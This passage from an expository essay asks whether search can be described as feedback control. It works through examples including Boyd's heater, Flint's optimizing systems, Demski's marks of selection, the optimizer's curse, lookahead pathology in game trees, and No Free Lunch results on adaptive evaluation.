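The plant in these loops is a mathematical function. In *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) survey *feedback optimization*, in which the plant is a physical system. They point out that solving a problem on a computer and then applying the answer is a feedforward method, open-loop with respect to the physical system even if the computer ran a loop to find the answer. In feedback optimization, each step of the algorithm changes a real input, and the algorithm uses a sensor's measurement of the result in place of a model's prediction.

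Boyd's heater can serve as an example. Suppose the owner no longer insists on 150°F and wants to minimise (T − 150)² + 8P, a penalty for missing that temperature plus the price of electricity. With surroundings at 70°F and one degree gained per watt, the best choice is 76 watts, which brings the plate to 146°F. If the surroundings are really at 65°F, 76 watts will leave it at 141°F. The feedback version measures T and repeatedly adjusts the power:

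P ← P − ε[2(T − 150) + 8],

where ε is the gain. The power stops changing only when T is 146, so it settles at 81 watts, the right choice for the colder surroundings. Nobody gave the controller 146 as a target, since that figure follows from the costs.

The controller doesn't require the temperature of the surroundings, but it does require an accurate figure for how much each extra watt warms the plate. If each watt actually adds 0.9 degrees and the controller uses 1, the plate still settles at 146°F, although the best temperature is now about 145.6°F.

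A real plate also takes time to warm up, and a controller that reacts too strongly before the plate has responded can make the loop unstable. Hauswirth and colleagues show this with a plant that oscillates before it settles and a cost of (y² − 1)², which is lowest when the plant's output y is 1 or −1. From their chosen starting point, the output would settle at 1 if the plant responded instantly, but with the delay it settles at 1, settles at −1 or diverges, depending on the gain. A standard stability calculation gives a limit of 0.25 on the gain near either minimum. The usual remedy is to make the algorithm slow compared with the plant, and *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) develops ways to tune it for nonlinear plants.

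The main application is to power grids, where demand and renewable generation keep changing while voltages and currents must stay within limits. *Online Feedback Optimization for Subtransmission Grid Control* (Ortmann, Maeght and colleagues, 2022) tests such a controller, including its robustness to model errors, on a benchmark of the real French subtransmission grid. In *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (October 2026), Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments and deployment on distribution feeders, the lines that carry power to local customers. They note that all this work assumes the grid has settled and leaves out the faster changes in frequency that follow a disturbance. *Hybrid Sequential Feedback Optimization for Wind Farm Power Maximization* (2026) applies the method to wind farms, and *Momentum-Accelerated Online Feedback Optimization for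 Power System Flexibility* (2025) adds momentum to it.

Dall'Anese and colleagues also make the comparison in the other direction, showing that an existing controller carries out a known optimization method. The controller is automatic generation control, which grid operators have used since the twentieth century. It measures the imbalance in each area, accumulates it over time and divides the correction among generators in fixed proportions. For example, if two generators have shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and the area is 90 megawatts short, they supply 60 and 30 megawatts. Of all the ways to cover the shortfall, this split minimises the sum of each generator's squared output divided by its share. The sum is 8,100, compared with about 9,110 for an even split.

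No part of this controller lists possible splits or compares them, which shows that a process can solve an optimization problem without searching. The result supports treating iterative optimization and control as one subject, but evidence that optimization is control doesn't automatically apply to search.

In the opinion paper *Towards a Systems Theory of Algorithms* (2024), Dörfler, He and colleagues propose extending the approach well beyond power grids. They argue for viewing algorithms as open dynamical systems that interact with other algorithms, physical systems and people.

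### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* puts the optimizer and the thing it optimizes inside one closed system. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system. So is a sealed building site with workers, materials and a blueprint, because the workers will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight. Colliding billiard balls are not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap is not one either, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Hubinger and colleagues exclude the bottle cap for a different reason.

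Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from 1 with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the current estimate mid-run, later steps correct the change and the program eventually returns exactly the same answer. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. Flint treats the whole physical computer as the system. The target configurations are those in which its memory holds the best answer, and the basin consists of those in which a working computer is running the algorithm.

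The basin in the square-root example is smaller than Flint suggests. According to the essay, the first estimate can be any number. But each step multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2), and that has the following effects:

- Positive estimates up to about 15.9 lead to √2.
- An estimate of −1 leads to −√2, where the function is equally low.
- An estimate of 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero.
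- An estimate of 20 jumps to −11.8 and then also leads to −√2.
- An estimate of 30 jumps to −78, and the numbers then grow without limit.

The last case shows the same instability as the table for 2x². The curvature at 30 is so high that even a step size of 0.001 is too large.

Flint's definition doesn't mention candidates or comparisons. If every search were an optimizing system because of a correcting loop like this one, that would be a strong argument for the reduction claim.

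### Searches that fit less well

Gradient descent can use the slope as its error in the functions that Lessard and colleagues consider, because only the best point has a slope of zero. If a function has two valleys of different depths, a loop that starts in the shallower one settles at the bottom, measures no error and stops. To find the deeper valley, a program has to start from several places and compare the values it reaches. Each run is a feedback loop, but the comparison happens outside all of them.

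Enumeration fits the feedback-loop analysis less well. Suppose a program examines four candidates with scores of 3, 9, 5 and 4, and remembers the best so far. If someone replaces the remembered candidate with the first one just after the program has examined the second, the program will return the candidate that scores 5, because it never goes back to the one that scores 9. The program also has no gain to tune and no error that shrinks by some factor at each step. The number of unexamined candidates does fall steadily to zero, but this shows only that the program will finish.

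Branching search can use feedback and still be just as fragile. In the chess example at the start, the program calculates that move B is worth 0 and then looks at the replies to move A. If someone changes B's stored value to −3 at that point, the program will examine both replies, correctly value A at −2 and play A, even though B is better.

Monte Carlo tree search is more robust because it measures the same moves repeatedly. Its update rule, Q ← Q + (r − Q)/N, is a feedback loop in which the simulation result r is the measurement and 1/N is the gain. If someone changes a move's average from 0.60 to 0.30 after 60 simulations, the resulting error falls to 0.03 by the move's 600th simulation. These loops make the estimates more accurate, but the program still has to choose a move by comparing the estimates.

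A comment on *Selection vs Control* describes an optimizer that has no loop. It takes a convex function (one with a single valley), differentiates it symbolically and solves for the point where the derivative is zero. For 2x² − 12x + 20, the derivative is 4x − 12, which is zero at x = 3. The program has no first estimate to improve and, like Boyd's open-loop heater, measures nothing along the way.

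Solving the equation may itself require a loop. To minimise x³ − 6x for positive x, for example, the program has to calculate √2, and might use Flint's method. That loop corrects an estimate of √2 but never evaluates x³ − 6x.

The algebraic optimizer shows that not all optimization is feedback. It doesn't directly contradict the reduction claim, which concerns explicit search, because it doesn't examine candidates. Enumeration is the harder case for that claim because it is plainly a search, but its results don't affect what it examines next.

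Another commenter defends Flint's definition by pointing out that the computer running the algebraic optimizer still follows a trajectory from an initial state to the answer. This is correct, and would also cover enumeration, but every program that finishes follows a trajectory to its final state. Flint's definition also requires the system to recover from disturbances, and the algebraic optimizer doesn't. If someone changes the 12 in its equation to an 8, it returns 2 instead of the answer to the original equation.

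The size of the target set is also a problem. The same commenter asks whether a system would still qualify if its target set excluded only one possible state. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, treats the exact definition of optimization as an open problem and lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases.

Without the requirement of robustness, the control description loses most of its usefulness. For gradient descent, it gives the step sizes that will fail, and it led Lessard and colleagues to a previously unknown failure. It gives no comparable prediction for the algebraic optimizer or a fixed enumeration, and an analyst must already know the answer to say which final states are the targets.

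## The case that selection remains, and the case that both are descriptions

Describing search as control predicts least about enumeration and branching search, where a program most clearly keeps several candidates and compares them. Some conclude that comparing candidates is a distinct activity, regardless of the loop around it. Others think selection and control are two ways of describing the same program, so there is no fact about which one search really is.

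### The four marks at both levels

A chess search has all four of Demski's marks of selection if we look at its candidate moves, and none of them if we look at its computations.

| Mark of selection | Candidate moves | Computations |
|---|---|---|
| The process can try any option | Yes: the program can score any legal move and come back to it later | No: the program runs one sequence of computations and can't reuse the time |
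| It gets direct feedback on each option | Yes, although the scores may be rough | No: a computation returns a score for a position, not for its own usefulness |
| Quality doesn't depend on earlier choices | Yes: examining a move doesn't make it better or worse | No: one result can make the next computation pointless |
| Only the final output matters | Yes: nobody has to play the rejected moves | No: every computation uses time |

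To calculate how useful a computation was, the program would have to determine which move it would have played without that computation and which of the two moves is better.

Demski acknowledges that the marks are not a definition. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer has perfect feedback and is still a controller, while game-tree search counts as selection despite its rough scores. A gambler's earlier plays do not change how good the slot machines are, but Demski still calls the gambler's problem control because every payoff is real. Demski thinks the best definition so far uses only the last mark, so that control is optimization in which every step counts, but gives natural selection as a counterexample. It is a clear case of selection, yet it runs continuously, with no final output. One commenter finds that natural selection has only one of the four marks, direct feedback.

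A defender of the reduction claim can accept the whole table. The right-hand column describes a controller, and the left-hand column describes the plant it acts on. To show that selection is something more, an opponent must argue that the controller would have nothing to do without a choice among candidates.

### Why a single candidate is never worth computing about

The metalevel MDP provides such an argument. The expected utility μ_i(s) that Hay and colleagues assign to candidate i already averages over everything the program might find out next, so

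E[μ_i(S′) | s] = μ_i(s),

where S′ is the state after one more computation. A computation may raise or lower the estimate, but it can't change it on average. If the program expected its estimate to rise, it should have raised the estimate already.

Now suppose that there is only one candidate. Stopping pays μ_1, so the value of a policy that starts in state s_0 is

V = E[μ_1(S_N)] − c·E[N] = μ_1(s_0) − c·E[N].

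This is highest when N, the number of computations, is zero. The program will return the candidate however much a computation would reveal about it, so it should not run any computations.

With two or more candidates, the program can return whichever looks best at the end, and the average of a maximum can be higher than the maximum of the averages. This is why the first simulation in the earlier example raised the expected payoff by 0.083. In general, if a is the candidate that looks best at the start, the benefit of a policy before subtracting the cost of its computations is

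E[max_i μ_i(S_N) − μ_a(S_N)].

The benefit of further computation is how much better the final choice is than the candidate that initially ranked first, judged by the final estimates and averaged over all possible results. It is zero unless the computation sometimes changes which candidate the program chooses. Any benefit the metalevel controller produces therefore comes from a choice among candidates.

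However, every controller also needs more than one available action. A thermometer is useless to a heater with only one setting. Boyd's heater has a range of power levels, and it picks one by a formula without estimating what the others would achieve. The argument proves that computation needs alternatives, but not that a program has to represent and compare them.

### The final choice as a control action

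A defender of the reduction claim can go further and remove the special step at the end. In the metalevel MDP, the action "stop" pays the highest estimate, and *Learning to select computations* (2017) likewise assumes that the agent makes the best decision given its beliefs once it stops. But we can replace "stop" with a separate action for each candidate, "return candidate 1", "return candidate 2" and so on, each of which pays that candidate's expected utility. The value of a state is then the largest of these numbers:

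- μ_i(s), for each candidate i that the program could return
- −c + E[V(S′) | s, E], for each computation E that it could run

After one winning simulation in the earlier example, returning the safe move is worth 0.5 and returning the uncertain one is worth 0.667. Simulating again is worth at least 0.670, so the controller simulates. The can-collecting robot uses an equation of the same form to choose between searching, waiting and recharging. The controller's maximum is the ordinary maximum over actions found in every MDP, though it looked like a separate act of selection.

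This is a good reply to the claim that the mathematics of search has an operation that the mathematics of control lacks. It also answers the complaint that the metalevel MDP simply assumes the comparison between candidates, since an optimal policy now makes that comparison.

The program still has candidates. Each "return" action needs a candidate to return, and the program must keep evidence about candidates it isn't currently examining. While the chess program examines the replies to move A, it has to store move B's value of 0. Boyd's heater, by contrast, would make the same next correction with no record of the power levels it had used.

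In a sense, this satisfies the strong reading of the reduction claim, because Demski's marks of selection now follow from facts about the plant and its costs. Apart from time, only the final output matters, because every computation has the same cost and only the "return" actions earn a reward. A candidate's quality doesn't depend on earlier choices, because computations don't change its utility. But we had to put these facts into the model when we described the plant, and Demski used the same facts to describe selection. The reduction works for the equations, but the system they describe still contains the stored alternatives.

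### Searching a map and searching the world

Another argument for keeping the distinction is that a controller that plans searches through alternatives inside a model of its surroundings. Demski points out that we can judge such a system as a selector, by whether it finds the plan that scores highest in its model, or as a controller, by whether its actions turn out well in the world. Someone who confuses these two standards is confusing the model with the world it represents.

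John Wentworth develops this idea in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. With a balance scale, they can take the rocks one by one, throw away any that outweigh the reference, and compare each of the others with the best so far, keeping the heavier. That is a search in the territory. They could instead weigh every rock, type the weights into a spreadsheet and follow the same procedure on the numbers. That is a search in the map, and afterwards they still have to go back and find the right rock.

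The algorithm is the same, but the search in the map can go wrong in more ways. The scale may drift, its readings may be too coarse, the spreadsheet may become corrupted, or the person may pick up the wrong rock at the end. Suppose the reference weighs 10 kg and the best two rocks weigh 9.8 and 9.2 kg. If the scale has drifted 0.3 kg too high when the person weighs the 9.8 kg rock, the spreadsheet will show 10.1 and the search will reject a rock that the balance would have accepted.

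A simulation inside a search program's loop changes the stored estimate of a move but not how good the move is. The phrase "steers toward good candidates" is therefore ambiguous, because the loop steers toward candidates with high estimates, and whether those candidates are good depends on how accurate the estimates are. A thermostat, by contrast, acts directly on the temperature it is meant to control, although it too may misread that temperature.

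One commenter on Wentworth's essay doubts that the distinction is real, arguing that a map is a physical object too, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. The point about storage is correct, but the map can still disagree with the territory. A mistake in the spreadsheet doesn't change the rock's weight, and more work on the spreadsheet may never reveal the mistake.

A better objection is that Wentworth's distinction doesn't match Demski's. Wentworth thinks it usually captures what people mean by contrasting selection and control, because alternatives that never happen exist only in a model. That is true of the missile's other flights, but the rejected rocks exist, and the search with the balance has all of Demski's marks of selection though it takes place entirely in the territory. Wentworth's argument shows that searching a model carries its own risk, but it doesn't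 settle whether comparing candidates also carries one.

### The optimizer's curse

Comparing candidates carries its own risk. The option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even when no individual estimate is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Suppose that several options are all worth 0. A program estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That option is worth 0, like the others, but its estimate is the highest of several random numbers. The table gives the average overestimate. The figures for up to 10 options are Smith and Winkler's, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The last figure comes from the tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

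| Number of options | Average overestimate of the one chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the chosen option's average overestimate is never negative, whatever the options are worth. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages 0.

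The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case were wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives larger ones. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the program picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. If the options are two units apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21. Errors that all the estimates share don't add to the curse, because they raise or lower every estimate together.

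A simple feedback loop doesn't turn unbiased errors into a bias in this way. Suppose Boyd's heater has a thermometer with a fixed error of about one degree, equally likely to be positive or negative. The plate may end up slightly too hot or too cold, but over many such heaters the average temperature is right. If each heater instead has ten of these thermometers and responds to the highest reading, that reading is 1.54 degrees too high on average, so with Boyd's gain of 10 the plates end up about 1.4 degrees too cold. The thermometers are no worse than before, so the bias comes entirely from picking the highest reading.

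*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the choices need not be bad. The program in the table loses nothing by its choice; it just overestimates the result. But the post is about decision trees, where one decision leads to another, and overestimating a later option can distort an earlier choice. Suppose one branch leads to 100 options each worth 0 and another to 10 options each worth 0.5. If the program values each branch by its highest estimate, the first looks worth 2.51 on average and the second 2.04. It will usually choose the worse branch, because more options give more chances of a large overestimate. The same can happen in Monte Carlo tree search when a program runs few simulations and passes the highest average up the tree.

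Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. Suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The best guess at an option's value is then half its estimate. The highest estimate averages 2.18, and the option it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average, which is what halving the estimate gives.

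Halving every estimate leaves the order unchanged, but if some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can change the choice. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 should shrink to 0.4, while an estimate of 1 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 should shrink only to 0.8, which makes the second option the better choice. This matters in tree search, where some moves have had far fewer simulations than others. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as valuing the winner accurately or keeping regret low.

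The remedy supports the reduction claim, because the estimates in the metalevel MDP are already corrected in this way. A program that follows the MDP with a correct prior will not overrate its choice on average, however many candidates it compares. But Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. Hay and colleagues had none for Go, so their program evaluated moves by their plain averages, which are subject to the curse. A control description can account for the curse only if it includes how many candidates the program compared and how reliable each estimate was.

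### When deeper search chooses worse

The curse concerns a single comparison or a few in a row, but a game-playing program makes one at every level of the tree. Errors can build up so fast that looking further ahead makes its moves worse. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random.

In a small model of a game, each position offers two moves. If the player to move is winning, exactly one move keeps the win, and if that player is losing, both moves lose. A program in a winning position looks a certain number of moves ahead and labels each position it reaches as won or lost, with an independent 10% chance of error for each label. It then works backward from these labels by minimax and guesses if both of its moves look equally good.

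| Moves ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |

Random guessing would succeed half the time. The errors grow because some conclusions need several labels to be right at once. If the opponent is to move and both replies leave the program winning, the program judges the position correctly only if it labels both replies correctly. With a 10% error rate per label, the probability of that is 0.81, so the error rate rises to 19% in one step. Other positions become slightly easier to judge, but not enough to make up for this.

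Deeper search usually improves play in chess, so real games must differ from the model. The most common explanation, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, whereas in the model a single move can turn a win into a loss. Another is that realistic errors behave differently from those in early models. Still, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that looking ahead was sometimes harmful in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a small sliding-tile game. *Thinking Too Much* describes the pathology as a practical problem in path-finding.

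Monte Carlo tree search can go wrong in the same way. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) built artificial games in which they could set the *critical rate*, the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a win into a loss. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more simulations eventually led to worse choices for all the other settings they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration bonus. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

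They also prove that this can happen even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. With a large enough exploration bonus, UCT spreads its simulations evenly over the tree and averages the results. If each position has two moves and every wrong move is fatal, then one level below the winning move all the positions are wins for the program, compared with half of those below the losing move. The difference halves with each further level and is about a tenth of a percentage point by the tenth. As the tree grows, most of its positions are deep, so the averages for the two moves become almost the same.

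The proof requires a bonus of about 330 for a search of 100 simulations, where UCB1 would use about 1.4. The experiments are more worrying because the effect appeared at much lower settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated that critical rates in chess were above 0.9 in 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled. But they did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and UCT showed few signs of doing so in an older family of artificial games.

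Under the metalevel MDP, if the program's probabilities are right, extra computation can never make the choice worse in expectation, apart from the cost of computing. The pathological programs don't meet that condition. Ordinary game-tree search treats uncertain labels as facts, and UCT treats the average over many bad moves as the value of a good one. In control terms, the loop works but its sensor is faulty, and Boyd had already warned that feedback passes on its sensor's errors. Here, however, the fault can arise inside the search, where an engineer who checked only the individual evaluations would not find it. In the small model, comparing labels makes a moderate error larger, and in Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof, averaging creates an error where the evaluations had none.

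### Two kinds of analysis

Near the end of *Selection vs Control*, Demski suggests that the two terms may classify ways of analysing a system rather than the systems themselves. Calling something a selection process means that it works internally by trying and evaluating options from some space, while calling it a controller describes how well it performs, however it works internally.

Either analysis can apply to either kind of system. When researchers ask how well a trained neural network will perform on new data, they treat the training process, a clear case of selection, as something that had one chance to produce a good result. When they look for beliefs, goals and plans inside a controller, they treat it as a selector. A chess program controls its game and selects between moves, so both analyses suit it.

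Demski was criticising a definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. One of that paper's co-authors agreed in a comment that these are two kinds of analysis, and compared them to the paper's distinction between the objective a trained system uses in its internal search and the objective its behaviour appears to pursue.

Some people who hold this view appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued that we take the *intentional stance* toward something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and that this is justified as far as the predictions succeed. On this approach, we should call a program a selector when that gives the simplest useful predictions, and a system need not cross a sharp line when it begins to search. A commenter on Wentworth's essay recalls that Dennett applied the stance even to a thermostat. Its goal is so abstract that the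 same device could regulate the water level in a tub or the speed of a car.

### Whether the description changes a prediction

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* thinks our predictions might depend on whether we call a system a selector or a controller, which they shouldn't if the terms are only ways of talking. Given a very unfamiliar input, a selector will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, because that is how selectors work, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether.

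For example, two delivery robots might always take the same route to a depot. One has a stored list that gives the correct turn at every junction. The other has a street map and compares routes before it leaves. As long as nothing changes, we can describe both as controllers that reach the depot, and we cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. If someone closes a road on the route and marks the closure on the map, the second robot will take a detour, while the first will drive up to the barrier.

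The co-author has little confidence in the general argument, with reason. A programmer could add instructions for closed roads to the first robot, which would then cope without comparing routes. In reply, Demski describes a rocket that has a model of the world and an explicit target but calculates its steering by formula, without any search. Such a system might handle strange conditions well. If nobody has marked the closure on the second robot's map, it will drive up to the barrier like the first. The co-author adds that the paper's team had looked for a way to define the distinction by behaviour alone and had not found one.

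Another possible test is to change the goal. NicholasKees and janus (2022) argue in *Searching for Search* that a general-purpose search must take its target as an input, so replacing the target should make the system look for something else. In Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, the target is the function that evaluates positions. However, a thermostat passes a simple version of this test whenever someone turns the dial. NicholasKees and janus also note that people often search without listing candidates. A chess player may look for threats first and rule out every plan that fails to meet them, without considering each one. An observer who expected a list of scored plans in the player's head would wrongly conclude that the player was not searching.

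Wentworth's rock example gives a clearer result, though the distinction it tests is whether a search uses a map. If someone changes the reference weight, the person with the spreadsheet can answer at once, while the person with the balance has to start again. If the scale drifts, the spreadsheet gives the wrong rock, but the balance still gives the right one. We can predict both outcomes by knowing which search uses a map. Calling the searches selection would not have helped, because both are.

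These cases support part of the two-descriptions view. A control description of the second robot that included the street map and the comparison of routes in the robot's internal state would predict the detour just as well as a selection description does. The choice of description matters when we leave details out, as we nearly always do. "It steers toward the depot" omits what we need to predict the detour, and "it picks the shortest route on its map" omits the fact that the map may be wrong. But which short description predicts well depends on what the robot stores and compares, not on the observer. Describing the first robot as a planner does not enable it to find a detour.

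## How far feedback can replace trying candidates

If search is only steering, a program that steers better should need to try fewer candidates, and one that steers perfectly should need only one. We can measure how close real problems come to this by comparing the best fixed (open-loop) schedule with the best adaptive (closed-loop) plan. In the earlier example with two candidate moves, only a plan that used feedback was worthwhile, but the amounts were tiny. In other problems, the gain from feedback can be zero or exponential.

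Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 1,000 at random and a guesser has to find it. If the only answers are "right" and "wrong", the guesser needs 500.5 guesses on average, whatever order they try the numbers in, because a wrong guess rules out only itself. If the answers are "higher" and "lower", the guesser can start in the middle and halve the range each time. They then need at most 10 guesses, and about 9 on average.

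Better answers save far more guesses when the guesser can use each one to choose the next guess. Suppose the guesser must submit all the guesses at once and gets the "higher" and "lower" answers back together. To be sure of identifying the number, the guesser has to include about every second number, or about 500 guesses in all. A guesser who sees each answer before guessing again can identify the number with nine guesses and use the tenth to name it.

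### No free lunch

The game with "right" and "wrong" answers is a small case of a general theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if one search algorithm beats another on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. The theorem covers algorithms that never try the same candidate twice and that learn about a problem only by scoring candidates. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write it as

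Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))),

for any two algorithms a and b, any number of evaluations m, any performance measure c and any level of performance k. Here f is one way of assigning scores to the candidates, Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a finds in its first m evaluations, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which an algorithm reaches performance k. The sum runs over every possible assignment of scores, with equal weight.

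Suppose three candidates can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. One program always tries candidates 1 and 2. Another tries candidate 1, then candidate 2 if the score was 1 or candidate 3 if it was 0. Each program finds a score of 1 in six of the eight cases. The second program responds to feedback but does no better, because the score of candidate 1 has no connection with the scores of the other two. Feedback can help a program choose its next candidate only if some structure links the candidates' scores.

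Comparing candidates still helps. A program that tries only one candidate finds a score of 1 in four of the eight cases, and a program that tries two and keeps the better one does so in six. Under the theorem's assumptions, the whole benefit of search comes from trying several candidates and keeping the best, not from choosing cleverly which to try. The program can also use feedback to decide when to stop. A guesser who hears "right" can stop, but without that answer would have to name all 1,000 numbers to be sure of having named the right one.

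Even comparing candidates can be useless. In cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, a researcher tests each one on data it was not trained on and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that keeping the algorithm with the *most* errors does equally well on average over all possible problems. The scores of the three candidates were themselves what the program was meant to optimize, whereas a test error is useful only as evidence of how an algorithm will do on further data, and it provides no such evidence if all problems are equally likely.

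### Problems with structure

The No Free Lunch theorems depend on averaging uniformly over all possible functions. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes a basic objection, that this enormous set contains many functions that would never arise in a real problem. Igel and Toussaint show that if all the problems in a set are equally likely, every algorithm performs the same on average if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates gives a problem that is also in the set.

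This distinction separates the two guessing games. With "right" and "wrong" answers, every problem has one winning number, and shuffling the answers only changes which number wins. Shuffling "higher" and "lower" answers could produce an impossible game, in which the answer to 100 is "lower" and the answer to 200 is "higher", so the hidden number would have to be both below 100 and above 200.

Few sets of problems meet the condition. With three candidates and two possible scores, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets do, or about 6%. With four candidates, 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint also show that ordinary assumptions violate the condition, such as a limit on how much the scores of neighbouring candidates can differ. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems exist for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

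Wolpert agrees that nobody has to believe in the uniform average, which he says was never meant to describe the world. But knowing that real problems are not uniform does not help in choosing an algorithm. A program that climbs toward high scores beats one that heads for low scores only on problems where high scores lie near other high scores, and there are as many possible problems where the reverse is true. The designer has to know or guess which kind of structure the problem has.

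### When adaptive evaluation helps

Structure is necessary for feedback to help, but it isn't sufficient. Researchers in information-based complexity, the branch of mathematics concerned with how many measurements a problem requires, have worked out many cases where feedback helps and many where it doesn't. The survey *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) begins with a case where it helps greatly. A continuous function rises steadily from −1 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and the program has to find where it crosses zero. The best fixed schedule spaces its n evaluations evenly and has a worst-case error of 1/(2(n + 1)). Bisection, which always evaluates the midpoint of the interval that must contain the zero, has a worst-case error of 1/2^(n+1).

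| Evaluations | Fixed grid | Bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.0000005 |

A fixed grid would need 1,023 evaluations to match ten steps of bisection. This is the higher-or-lower game again, played on a continuous line.

Suppose the program must find the lowest value of a function on the interval from 0 to 1, knowing only that the function's slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction. This problem also has structure, since nearby points must have similar values. Ten evenly spread evaluations leave every point within 0.05 of an evaluated one. The true minimum is therefore at most 0.05 below the lowest value found, and a program that guesses the middle of this range is wrong by at most 0.025. An adaptive program can do no better in the worst case. If every evaluation returns zero, the program has no reason to prefer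 one region to another, and wherever it places its ten points, the function could still dip to -0.05 somewhere.

The general result is that adaptive measurement can reduce the worst-case error in linear problems by at most a factor of two. In a linear problem, the unknown function belongs to a set that is convex (it contains every average of its members) and symmetric (if it contains f, it also contains −f). Each measurement is linear, such as the function's value at a point, and so is the quantity to be computed, such as the function's integral or the function itself.

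To prove this, we run the best adaptive program, whose worst-case error is e, on a function for which every measurement comes out as zero, and write down the measurements it makes as a fixed list. If two functions f and g in the set give the same results on this list, then h = (f − g)/2 and −h are also in the set and give only zeros. The adaptive program therefore returns the same answer for h and −h, and for at least one of them it must be wrong by at least the size of the solution for h. That size is half the distance between the solutions for f and g, so the distance is at most 2e. A program that makes the measurements on the list, picks any function in the set that fits the results and returns its solution will therefore be wrong by at most 2e.

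Krieg and Ullrich report that a similar limit applies to finding a minimum, although that is not a linear problem. For a convex and symmetric set of functions, finding the lowest value adaptively is as hard, within a factor of two, as approximating the whole function from a fixed set of points. Choosing points adaptively therefore helps surprisingly little in global optimization, even though the task is almost purely a search for the best candidate.

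But this is a worst-case result, and most functions are not the worst case. Suppose the program in the example finds a value of 0.4 at x = 0.25 and a value of 0 at x = 0.75. The slope limit means that the function cannot fall below zero within 0.4 of the first point, so the program can ignore everything from 0 to 0.65, much as a chess program skips a branch. Krieg and Ullrich conclude that if adaptive methods clearly do better in some application, a convex and symmetric set is the wrong description of the problems that arise there.

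Without symmetry, feedback can help more. *On the power of adaption and randomization* (2024) gives an example that resembles tree search. The unknown is a long list of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1, arranged as a tree in which no number is larger than the one above it. When an adaptive program reads a small number, it can skip the part of the tree below it, since all the numbers there are at least as small. After n readings, a simple adaptive method has an error of at most 1/(n + 3), while no fixed schedule can reduce the error much faster than 1/√n.

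In October 2026, Krieg, Novak and Ullrich proved a limit to such gains in *On the power of adaption and randomization 2*. They drop the requirement of symmetry and let the adaptive program make random choices. With 2n − 1 fixed measurements, a program can always get an error within a factor of 27n of the best adaptive error with n measurements, which is a factor of 540 at n = 20. The limit doesn't apply to the zero-finding problem, because the position of a zero is not a linear function of the values. There, the error of a grid with 39 points is about 26,000 times that of bisection with 20.

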